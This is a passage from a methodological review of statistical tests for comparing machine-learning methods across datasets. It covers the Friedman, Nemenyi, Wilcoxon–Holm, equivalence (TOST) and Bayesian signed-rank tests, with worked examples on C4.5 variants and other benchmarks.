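Each family of tests in Novaes and colleagues has 15 tests, one for each pair of six classifiers. They had already used the same splits to choose the best of four training settings for each classifier, so the full set of candidates was 24 trained versions, which form 276 pairs. Choosing the best setting this way inflates each classifier's results. Some of the inflation cancels out in the comparisons because every classifier had four attempts, but a classifier whose results vary more between settings gains more from the selection.

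Selection probably did less harm in the URL study. The researchers reduced 12 format variants to six by keeping the best of each type. The three programs for extracting text scored almost identically, and one image-reading model was far ahead of the other two, so luck could not have mattered much in either choice. Ayyad and colleagues report evaluating 76 configurations, so readers can at least take the search into account. Their best method had an average error only 3–11% lower than the strongest baseline, and part of that advantage may come from being the best of many.

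Researchers can also be selective in which metrics they report. The URL study ran its Wilcoxon tests on recall, the share of the real addresses that a method finds. Pooling all six formats raised recall from 0.81 to 0.95 but cut precision from 0.60 to 0.19. The paper reports both metrics, but a paper that omitted precision could have presented the same pooling as a pure gain, even with a valid correction for all 62 tests.

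Perneger's advice to describe every test is most useful here, even for researchers who reject the rest of his argument. If a paper states how many variants, settings and metrics the researchers tried, a reader can multiply the smallest p-value by that number to get a rough Bonferroni correction. Choosing the variant on one set of datasets and testing it once on others is better still. The earlier search then does not count towards the family, because the new datasets were not used to choose the variant.

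## Comparing many methods at once

Holm's procedure starts from a separate test for every pair of methods. Demšar recommended starting instead with the Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If the difference is significant, a follow-up test compares the average ranks pair by pair, and a critical difference diagram displays the result.

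### The Friedman test on four versions of C4.5

Demšar applied the test to the same four versions of C4.5 that illustrated Holm's procedure. One is untuned, and the other three have m, cf or both settings tuned. The table gives the AUCs of the two versions missing from the first C4.5 table, and the ranks of all four. A rank of 1 is best, and tied versions share the average of their ranks.

| Dataset | AUC, tuned cf | AUC, tuned both | Rank, untuned | Rank, tuned m | Rank, tuned cf | Rank, tuned both |
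|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 0.771 | 0.798 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| breast cancer | 0.590 | 0.569 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.968 | 0.967 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cmc | 0.654 | 0.657 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 0.886 | 0.898 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| iris | 0.916 | 0.931 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| liver disorders | 0.609 | 0.685 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| lung cancer | 0.563 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
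| lymphography | 0.866 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| primary tumor | 0.965 | 0.962 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| rheum | 0.614 | 0.669 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| voting | 0.975 | 0.975 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wine | 0.946 | 0.970 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average rank** | – | – | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the k methods is equally likely on each dataset, so each method has an expected average rank of (k + 1)/2, which is 2.5 here. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a statistic in 1937 that measures how far the average ranks Rⱼ on N datasets spread around that value:

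χ²_F = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4].

The four squared average ranks add up to 26.105, and k(k + 1)²/4 is 25, so the statistic is 8.4 × 1.105, or 9.28. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom. The critical value at the 0.05 level is 7.81, and the p-value is about 0.026.

Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that this approximation rejects too rarely. Their correction uses the fact that the statistic cannot exceed N(k − 1), the value it takes when every dataset ranks the methods in the same order:

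F_F = (N − 1)χ²_F / [N(k − 1) − χ²_F].

Here the maximum is 42, so F_F is 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28), or 3.69. The critical value of the F distribution with k − 1 = 3 and (k − 1)(N − 1) = 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, so Demšar rejects the null hypothesis. The p-value is about 0.020.

Both distributions are approximations. Demšar's rule of thumb is that the chi-squared version is adequate with more than ten datasets and more than five methods, and he points to tables of exact critical values for smaller comparisons. His example does not meet this rule. The formula assumes that there are no ties. Adjusting for the ties in this table raises the statistic from 9.28 to 10.23.

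With only two methods, the Friedman test is equivalent to the sign test, so it ignores how large a win is. The parametric alternative, repeated-measures analysis of variance, uses the scores themselves but assumes that they are normally distributed and that the differences between any two methods have the same variance. Demšar thinks that results on benchmark datasets probably violate these assumptions. When Friedman compared the two tests on 56 problems, they agreed at the 0.05 level on 50.

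### The Nemenyi critical difference

The Friedman test shows only that some of the methods differ. To find out which, Demšar recommends a test that Peter Nemenyi published in 1963. It declares two methods different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference,

CD = q × √[k(k + 1)/(6N)].

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks under the null hypothesis that all orderings are equally likely. A method's rank on one dataset then has variance (k² − 1)/12. Because two methods cannot share a rank, their ranks have covariance −(k + 1)/12. The difference between two ranks therefore has variance k(k + 1)/6, and averaging over N datasets divides this by N.

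The factor q adjusts for the number of pairs. It comes from the distribution of the range, the difference between the largest and smallest of k normally distributed values. At the 0.05 level it is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten.

For the four versions of C4.5, the standard error is √(20/84), or 0.488, and the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap, between the untuned version and the one with both settings tuned, is 3.143 − 1.964 = 1.18, so no pair differs significantly, even though the overall test rejected the hypothesis that the four versions are equivalent.

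This can happen because the Friedman statistic adds up the deviations of all four versions, while the Nemenyi test compares one pair at a time. Here two versions are well ahead of the average and two are well behind, and all four deviations count towards the 9.28. If the best and worst versions had kept their ranks while the other two both averaged about 2.5, the largest gap would still be 1.18, but the Friedman statistic would be only 5.9, too small to reject the null hypothesis.

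The Nemenyi test can also find a difference when the Friedman test does not. This would happen if the largest gap in average rank were 1.26 and the other two versions were midway between the best and worst. When all the methods are equivalent, the Nemenyi test alone keeps false alarms near 5%, so running the Friedman test first only makes it harder to detect a difference. When the Friedman test finds a difference but the Nemenyi test does not, as with C4.5, Demšar says that a researcher can conclude only that some of the methods differ. This occurred in a few cases out of a thousand in his experiments.

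Testing only whether the tuned versions beat the untuned one takes three comparisons instead of six. The Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the same formula with a smaller q, based on a significance level of α/(k − 1). For four methods q is 2.394, which lowers the critical difference to 1.17. The improvement in average rank from tuning both settings (1.179) is now significant, but the improvement from tuning m alone (1.143) is slightly too small. Both are significant under Holm's procedure, applied to the same average ranks.

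### Reading a critical difference diagram

A critical difference diagram places each method on a line at its average rank. Demšar puts the best ranks on the right, but many diagrams reverse this. A separate line above the axis shows the length of the critical difference. Thick horizontal bars join groups of methods, and two methods differ significantly unless a bar joins them.

At the 0.05 level, one bar joins all four versions of C4.5. At the 0.10 level, the critical difference is 1.12 and there are two overlapping bars. One joins the untuned version to the version with only cf tuned, and the other joins the cf-only version to the two versions with tuned m. The untuned version is therefore significantly worse than both versions with tuned m, but the data are insufficient to place the cf-only version in either group. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that it belongs to both,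 since it cannot be equivalent to two versions that differ from each other.

A bar means that the datasets are not enough to reach a conclusion about whether the methods differ, as *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) explains. Many readers instead take it as proof that the methods perform equally well. The documentation of *GraphNetz* (2026), a framework for comparing neural networks that process graphs, encourages this mistake by stating that the diagram shows which models are "statistically interchangeable". Rajabinasab and colleagues likewise write that pairs without a significant difference count as statistically similar.

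A comparison of nine neural networks in *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) shows how misleading the other reading can be. The networks assigned recordings of values over time, such as heartbeats, to categories. On 85 datasets with one measurement per time step, a network called ResNet was significantly better than the other eight. On 12 datasets with several measurements per time step, there were no significant differences among the nine, and one bar joined ResNet to networks that had scored very poorly on the 85 datasets.

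The researchers blamed the small number of datasets, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. They compared nine methods, which form 36 pairs, using pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. With 12 datasets, an exact test could have produced the first rejection only if one network had beaten another on all 12, or had lost on only one, where the difference between them was the smallest.

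### How the other methods change the verdict

A method's average rank is 1 plus the sum, over its rivals, of the share of datasets on which each rival beats it, with ties counting half. The gap between two methods' average ranks therefore depends on their results against the other methods as well as against each other. The gap between untuned C4.5 and C4.5 with tuned m is 1.143. Half of it (0.571) is the paired dominance between the two, and the other half comes from their results against the other two versions.

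Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that a mean-ranks test's conclusion about methods A and B depends on the pool, the set of methods being compared. Their first example compares five methods on 20 datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent, with ranks in brackets.

| Datasets | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
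| 1–10 | 50 (5) | 80 (1) | 55 (4) | 60 (3) | 65 (2) |
| 11–20 | 80 (3) | 50 (4) | 45 (5) | 85 (2) | 90 (1) |
| Average rank | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A and B each win ten times by 30 points, so the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give a p-value of 1. But the other three methods fall between A and B when B wins, which puts B four ranks ahead, and none do when A wins, which puts A only one rank ahead. The average ranks therefore differ by 1.5. This exceeds the critical difference of 1.4 that Benavoli and colleagues calculate with Bonferroni's correction, so B is significantly better according to the test on average ranks.

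Other methods can also hide a real difference. In the second example, B scores 1.5 standard deviations higher than A on average, and the other three methods are much stronger than both. Over 20 datasets, the sign test has a 0.94 probability of detecting the difference between A and B, and the mean-rank test has a 0.046 probability, both without correction for multiple tests. The three strong methods nearly always take the top ranks, so A and B are almost never more than one rank apart. But the standard error is calculated as if they could be up to four ranks apart, which makes the variance five times as large as for two methods alone. B then has to win on all 20 datasets for the difference to be significant. With the Nemenyi correction for five methods, the critical difference would be 1.36, and even 20 wins would not be enough.

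Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, explain that the formula for the standard error holds only when all the methods are equivalent, and that it typically gives too large a value when they are not. It can also give too small a value. Suppose a coin toss on each of 20 datasets decides whether A ranks first and B last or the reverse, with three other methods always in between. A and B are equally good overall, but the Nemenyi test declares them different in about 11.5% of experiments. The Friedman test does not prevent these errors, because it rejects in the same experiments. Benavoli and colleagues point out more generally that the mean-rank test does not keep the family-wise error rate below α when some methods differ and others do not.

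They also checked real results from seven classifiers on 54 datasets. For four of the 21 pairs, whether the mean-rank test found a significant difference depended on which other classifiers were included. One of these pairs was naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version of it. The researchers added two of the other five classifiers to this pair in all ten possible ways, and the mean-rank test found a significant difference in seven cases but not in the other three. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, since it uses only the scores of the two classifiers being compared.

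A researcher could benefit from this dependence, deliberately or not, by including weaker variants of a new method. When the new method beats a rival, its variants tend to beat the rival too and push it further down the ranking, but when the rival wins, the variants finish below both. With three such variants, the new method ranks four places above the rival when it wins and one place below when it loses. It could lose to the rival on 14 of 20 datasets and still have the better average rank, 1.7 against 2.2.

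### Pairwise tests and what they cost

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the mean-rank test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests, or with sign tests if the differences are not symmetric, and correcting for the number of pairs. The table shows the results of both approaches for the four versions of C4.5 at the 0.05 level.

| Pair | Gap in average rank | Nemenyi (CD 1.25) | Wilcoxon p-value | Holm threshold | Wilcoxon with Holm |
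|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, tuned m | 1.143 | No difference found | 0.0073 | 0.0083 | Different |
| Untuned, tuned both | 1.179 | No difference found | 0.012 | 0.010 | No difference found |
| Tuned cf, tuned both | 0.929 | No difference found | 0.022 | 0.0125 | No difference found |
| Tuned cf, tuned m | 0.893 | No difference found | 0.057 | 0.017 | No difference found |
| Tuned m, tuned both | 0.036 | No difference found | above 0.3 | 0.025 | No difference found |
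| Untuned, tuned cf | 0.250 | No difference found | above 0.8 | 0.05 | No difference found |

The Wilcoxon tests detect one difference that the Nemenyi test misses. Sign tests with Holm's correction would detect none, since their smallest p-value is 0.022.

The version with both settings tuned has the best average rank but is not significantly better than the untuned version, while the second-ranked version is. A critical difference diagram cannot show this clearly, because a bar from first place to last would also join the second-ranked and untuned versions, the only pair that differs significantly.

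Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2017) warned about this problem in *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1*, where they replaced the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon tests and Holm's procedure, though it did not arise in their results. It later arose in *Deep learning for time series classification*, which used the same method to compare ResNet with other leading classifiers on 85 datasets. ResNet did not differ significantly from COTE or HIVE-COTE, two systems that combine many classifiers, but COTE and HIVE-COTE differed significantly from each other. The researchers had to correct the misleading impression in the text. A list or matrix of the significant pairs avoids this problem.

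Significant differences can form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Suppose there are 20 datasets of each of three kinds. From best to worst, the methods rank A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Each method has an average rank of 2, but A beats B on 40 of the 60 datasets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. A sign test on each pair gives a p-value of 0.013, which is below Holm's first threshold of 0.0167, so all three differences are significant.

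*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) connects these problems to voting theory. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Ranking by average rank violates this condition, and majority votes between pairs can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

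Gordienko and colleagues found both failures in a benchmark of older language models that covers 57 school and university subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy and response time as voters. Majority voting produced circles in 51 subjects, and adding one model reversed the order of two others by average rank in 44. Circles cannot occur if, for example, the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined.

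With pairwise tests, the other methods in the comparison can still affect whether A and B differ significantly. The p-value for A and B no longer depends on the other methods, but Holm's threshold does. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, using time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. They took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others from a collection of 19. The Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction gave four different patterns of significant differences among the original four, depending on which classifiers were added. The most common pattern appeared in only 1,876 of the 3,876 cases.

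Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction also need more datasets than the Nemenyi test. With ten methods, they need at least 11 datasets to find any difference. The Nemenyi test can find differences with only five, since its critical difference is then 6.1 and two average ranks can differ by as much as 9. It can work with fewer datasets because it uses the other eight methods as evidence about each pair, which Benavoli and colleagues criticise.

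If researchers do use ranks on a handful of datasets, they should calculate exact p-values. Eisinga and colleagues provide a fast way to calculate them and apply it to a comparison of 11 methods for analysing genetic measurements on four performance indicators. After Bonferroni's correction, one of the 55 pairs differed significantly under the normal approximation, and four did under the exact calculation. The paper's reviewers questioned whether the four indicators were independent, and exact p-values do not address that concern.

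*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes presenting pairwise results as a range of plausible ranks for each model, using paired t-tests with Holm's procedure. The idea also works with the Wilcoxon results for C4.5. A version's best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of versions significantly better than it, and its worst is 4 minus the number significantly worse. The untuned version could rank anywhere from 2 to 4, the version with tuned m from 1 to 3, and the other two from 1 to 4. These ranges, unlike a bar, make it hard to mistake a lack of evidence for equality.

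### The multi-comparison matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose dropping both average ranks and corrections for multiple testing. Their multi-comparison matrix has a row and a column for each method, and each cell holds the mean difference in score, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. The methods appear in order of mean score. Adding or removing a method doesn't change the entries for pairs of other methods, so papers that use the same results will report the same values for any pair they share.

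One of their matrices compares five classifiers on 108 datasets. These are four of its ten pairs:

| Pair | Mean difference in accuracy | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET, ROCKET | +0.0119 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 |
| MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | +0.0127 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 |
| ROCKET, InceptionTime | +0.0041 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | +0.0033 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 |

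The significant difference in the last row is smaller than the non-significant one above it, and both are below half a percentage point. A critical difference diagram would show neither fact. *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of time-series classifiers, includes such matrices alongside a ranking of 40 classifiers.

The matrix prints p-values below 0.05 in bold, which covers eight of the ten pairs in this example. After Holm's correction, the pairs in the second and fourth rows of the table would no longer be significant, leaving six. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that the risk of error for each pair matters more than the risk for the whole study. They add that correction gives researchers an incentive to pad a table, because including enough other methods lets them report that a new method is "not significantly" worse than the best existing one.

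They encourage readers to treat the p-value as a description of how strongly the two sets of scores differ, not as a prediction about new datasets. The bold type undermines that advice, and a reader who scans the matrix for bold cells risks the usual false alarms from many tests. Ordering the methods by mean score also brings back the assumption that a one-point gain means the same on every dataset, which average ranks were meant to avoid. This may be acceptable for accuracy on similar tasks, but a mean over errors in different units would be meaningless.

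### Magnitude-aware ranks

Rajabinasab and colleagues keep the average ranks and try to make them reflect the size of each win. Their method, MARS (Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics), multiplies a method's rank on each dataset by a weight:

(best score − worst score) / (method's score − worst score).

The best method has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a method's score approaches the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst method, so MARS gives that method the largest of the other weights plus the largest step between neighbouring weights. MARS then averages the weighted ranks and compares them using a Nemenyi critical difference, rescaled to the spread of the weighted ranks.

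The evidence for MARS is six synthetic scenarios that Rajabinasab and colleagues designed to show where ordinary ranks fail. In one, method A beats B by a wide margin on 20 datasets and loses narrowly on 20 others, while method C is always far behind. The last two columns follow from the MARS formula.

| Method | Accuracy, datasets 1–20 | Accuracy, datasets 21–40 | Average rank | MARS score | MARS score without C |
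|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 9.80 | – |

A and B tie on ordinary ranks, but MARS puts A clearly ahead, as most people would. MARS loses this advantage if C is removed, because with only two methods the winner on each dataset always scores 1 and the loser always scores 4, whatever the margin. MARS can measure the gap between A and B only relative to a third method, so its results depend on which methods are compared even more than ordinary average ranks do. If C had scored 0.49 instead of 0.30, B's MARS score would have been about 46 instead of 3.75.

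Another scenario raises doubts about the rescaled critical difference. It simulates eight methods on 40 datasets, with base accuracies of 0.92 for method A and 0.85 for method D. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.02 affects each method separately, so A should beat D on about 99% of datasets, yet MARS finds no significant difference between them. Rajabinasab and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the random variation could reverse the order of the two methods' scores. But part of the variation they count comes from the difficulty of the dataset, which raises or lowers both scores together and so cannot reverse their order. They advise basing strict rejections on Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure, and let researchers decide whether to use MARS instead of ordinary ranks, alongside them or not at all.

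When errors are scaled by the best and worst scores on each dataset, a pairwise test can also depend on which other methods are included. *Beyond IID* ran its Wilcoxon tests on errors scaled this way. Adding a version that fails badly on one dataset would shrink the scaled differences between the other versions on that dataset and lower the ranks of those differences in every Wilcoxon test between them, even though their raw errors had not changed. It would not affect sign tests, or Wilcoxon tests on a scale fixed in advance, such as error relative to one simple baseline.

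## Testing for a difference large enough to matter

Every test so far has had the null hypothesis that two methods do not differ at all. With many units, a test can reject this hypothesis because of a difference too small to matter. If a test on few units fails to reject it, the methods may be equally good, or there may be too little data to detect a difference.

*Time for a change*, by Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon, shows both problems in a comparison of five learning programs on 54 datasets. J48 (a version of C4.5) and a variant that grafts extra branches onto the finished tree had almost the same accuracy, yet the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value below 0.001. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, two extensions of naive Bayes, the p-value was 0.65, which does not show whether they are equivalent.

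Settling such cases requires a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Differences smaller than the margin, in either direction, form the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). With a margin of one percentage point, the region runs from −1 to +1 percentage points.

### An interval for the typical difference

Readers can compare a confidence interval for the difference with whatever margin suits them. To compute one from the Wilcoxon test, we subtract a candidate value from every paired difference and test the results against zero. The interval contains every candidate that the test does not reject. This is called inverting the test.

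There is no need to test each candidate separately, because after the subtraction the rank sum of the losses equals the number of Walsh averages below the candidate. In the C4.5 table, 17 of the 105 Walsh averages are below 0.0015. The critical value is 21, so the test rejects 0.0015. For 0.004 the count is 24, so the test does not reject it. The interval already given for this table, 0.003 to about 0.028, therefore runs from the 22nd smallest Walsh average to the 22nd largest.

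The bootstrap gives an interval for the mean. The simplest version, the percentile interval, covers the middle 95% of the resampled averages. Here, the resampling is repeated 10,000 times.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted Wilcoxon test | 0.013 (Hodges–Lehmann) | 0.003 to 0.028 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0155 (mean) | 0.006 to 0.026 |
| t-interval | 0.0155 (mean) | 0.004 to 0.027 |

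All three intervals exclude zero and include 0.01. Tuning m probably helps, but someone who needs an AUC gain of 0.01 to justify the extra work cannot decide from this table whether to tune it.

The Wilcoxon interval can only have certain coverage levels, because the counts are whole numbers. Here the level is 95.1%. With nine datasets, the nearest levels are 94.5% and 96.1%, according to a University of Minnesota teaching page. According to the same page, R's standard function changes its interval when the data contain ties or zeros, although neither should affect it. This calculation therefore keeps the zeros for lung cancer and mushroom.

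The bootstrap interval is about an eighth narrower than the t-interval because it makes no allowance for having estimated the spread from only 14 values. The problem becomes serious with three runs, where the 95% percentile interval stretches from the smallest difference to the largest. If the differences are symmetric, that range misses the true value in one experiment out of four. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, combines a paired bootstrap with a permutation test to judge small gains over a few runs. This guards against false alarms, but with three runs the permutation test's smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, so no gain can pass both tests at the 0.05 level. *AllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents allocate their use of tools, avoids the difficulty by bootstrapping differences over 24 paired seeds.

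An interval can also be too coarse to support a claim of no difference. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested whether readers could tell a model's poems from human ones. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the difference in how often readers labelled the two kinds "human" was zero, with an interval from −0.167 to 0.167. Each reader's difference was a multiple of one third, so every Walsh average was a multiple of one sixth. The interval extends one such step to either side of zero, so it is compatible with a typical difference of ten percentage points.

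### Showing that two methods are equivalent

To claim that two methods perform the same, a researcher needs a test whose null hypothesis is that they differ by at least the margin. The usual choice is two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin m, one test has the null hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower, and the other that it is +m or higher. If both reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −m and +m. TOST needs no correction for running two tests, because the claim requires both to reject.

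TOST gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% level. For the C4.5 table, the interval runs from the 26th smallest Walsh average, 0.0045, to the 26th largest, 0.026. The data therefore establish equivalence at a margin of 0.03, but not at 0.02 or 0.01.

At 0.03, tuning is both significantly better and practically equivalent, and these results are compatible. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same combination. All 12 language models performed equivalently in the two languages within a margin of ten points, but McNemar's test detected a difference for four of them, none larger than 4.8 points.

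Equivalence can take a great deal of data to establish. If two methods have exactly the same average, showing this in 80% of experiments requires about

8.6 × (σ/m)²

units, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the C4.5 table σ is 0.020, so a margin of 0.01 would take about 36 datasets. If the true difference were half the margin, it would take about 100. For two language models of equal accuracy where exactly one is right on 10% of questions, a one-point margin takes about 8,600 questions.

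Developers often describe compressed language models as "near-lossless" after a test finds no significant drop in accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) objects that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. Its researchers committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence, and tested for equivalence with TOST instead.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

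A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one method is better, which neither TOST nor the Wilcoxon test does. It starts with a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) introduced a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test. *Time for a change* uses this version with a margin of one percentage point of accuracy, which it describes as reasonable for classification but not necessarily elsewhere.

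Many priors describe a single number, such as the average difference. The Dirichlet process is a prior over the whole distribution of differences, so the test does not need to assume symmetry. In practice, the default prior amounts to one artificial dataset with a difference of zero, which counts half as much as a real one. The computation has four steps:

1. Add the artificial zero to the list of paired differences.
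2. Draw random weights that add up to 1, one for each entry. Technically, they come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 for the artificial entry and 1 for each real one.
3. Take every pair of entries, including each entry with itself, and give the pair the product of its two weights. Add up the weights of the pairs whose average difference is below −m, inside the margin and above +m. This gives three shares that sum to 1.
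4. Repeat many times (150,000 in the paper) and count how often each share is the largest.

Dividing the three counts by the number of repetitions gives the probabilities that one method is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the other is practically better. The researchers draw a conclusion if one of these probabilities exceeds 0.95. That threshold is right for someone who considers a wrong conclusion 20 times as bad as no conclusion.

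| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | First practically better | Equivalent | Second practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Naive Bayes, AODE | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |

The tests disagree most clearly in the first row. The Wilcoxon test shows a significant difference between J48 and its grafted variant because one is slightly ahead fairly consistently, while the Bayesian test classes them as equivalent because the lead is almost always under a point. In the last row, the Wilcoxon test decisively rejects the null hypothesis, but the Bayesian test is inconclusive at the 0.95 level.

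These probabilities are easy to misread. According to the documentation of *bSignedRankTest*, an R function that runs the test, each one is the probability that its region is the most probable of the three. Suppose that 40% of the pairwise averages over all possible datasets were inside the margin and 30% were on each side of it. With enough datasets, the reported probability of equivalence would approach 1, even though 60% of the averages were outside the margin.

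For the C4.5 table with a margin of 0.01, the test gives a probability of about two in three that the tuned version is practically better and one in three that the two versions are equivalent. A Bayesian sign test, which counts single differences instead of pairs of differences, gives equivalence a probability of about three in four, because six gains exceed 0.01 and the other eight differences are within it. Neither test gives a probability close to 0.95.

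Critics of Bayesian tests object that the prior is a choice. Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon checked how much that choice matters by moving the artificial dataset that represents the prior from zero to an infinitely large win for one method, and then for the other. The probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904. They call the effect minor, and with 54 datasets it is, but it can still decide a borderline case. The probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better than grafted J48 was 0.955 with the default prior and 0.944 with the least favourable one, so a threshold of 0.95 would give different conclusions. The prior would matter more with five datasets, where the artificial one would supply 9% of the total weight instead of 1%.

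The choice of model can affect the result more than the choice of prior. The four researchers prefer a hierarchical model, which also uses the spread of the cross-validation results within each dataset. For AODE against J48, the signed-rank version gives a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better. The hierarchical model gives a probability of 0.46 that AODE is practically better and 0.51 that the two are practically equivalent.

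Much of the benefit comes from the margin rather than from Bayesian statistics. The researchers also compared the programs on each dataset separately, using a Bayesian form of Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test. With their prior, the posterior gives exactly the same numbers as the ordinary test. The ordinary test found 199 significant differences in 540 comparisons. Adding the margin confirmed 142 of them, left 51 undecided and reclassified six as equivalences. It also found equivalence in 74 of the 341 non-significant comparisons. TOST with the same margin would have found all 80 equivalences and perhaps a few more, because it allows up to 5% of the probability beyond each end of the margin instead of 5% in total.

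### Winning three runs out of four

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) objected to margins in units of the score because the right size depends on the problem. They proposed estimating how often method A beats method B when both are retrained. The researcher trains both methods k times, changing the data split, starting weights and other random choices each time, and uses the same choices for both runs in a pair where possible. The share of pairs that A wins estimates P(A > B), and a percentile bootstrap over the pairs gives a 95% interval.

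If the interval's lower end is at or below 0.5, the researcher draws no conclusion. If the lower end is above 0.5 but the upper end is at or below 0.75, the researcher concludes that the advantage is too small to matter. Otherwise, the researcher concludes that A is better. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because, in five case studies with models such as BERT, a 2018 language model, it separated noise from the improvements that papers were then publishing. They left the final value to "community standards".

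In simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. Requiring the average score to improve by a fixed amount missed about 90%, partly because that amount was larger than many of the differences the simulation counted as meaningful. The fixed amount was about two standard deviations of a single run's score, while a win rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of only 0.95 standard deviations if the runs are independent and normally distributed.

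A can also pass the rule while winning fewer than 75% of the runs. With the 29 runs that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend, 20 wins (69%) are enough, because the interval then starts at about 0.52 and ends well above 0.75. With fewer than about 60 runs, any interval that lies above 0.5 also reaches past 0.75, so the 75% threshold never affects the result. The figure of 29 comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins within pairs is less powerful, so with 29 runs a method with a true win rate of 75% would pass in about 83% of experiments, not the intended 95%.

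Later papers have kept the win rate but not the 75% threshold. *RigidBench* (2026), which tests whether video generators follow the physics of solid objects, reports a matched probability of improvement with paired bootstrap intervals and compares it with 0.5. Oh (2026), in *Position*, cites the 75% criterion but chooses a more lenient 60%. Oh applies this threshold to ten public leaderboards, along with checks on effect size and on whether the ranking stays the same when a few tasks are removed. In more than half of the comparisons among top models, the leader fails at least one check.

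*RigidBench* also counts wins over test examples and Oh counts them over tasks, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues counted them over retrained models. They stated that their analysis does not cover finished models that researchers can only query. Like paired dominance, a win rate ignores the size of each win.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can change the result. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) compares complex methods for combining several kinds of data with a simple baseline. For one method, CoupledMamba, the probability of being practically better than the baseline was 0.64 with a margin of half a point, 0.30 with one point and 0.04 with two. The probability of equivalence rose from 0.28 to 0.67 to 0.95. The researchers call their overall conclusions robust, but for CoupledMamba the more probable verdict changed from better to equivalent when the margin increased from half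 a point to one point.

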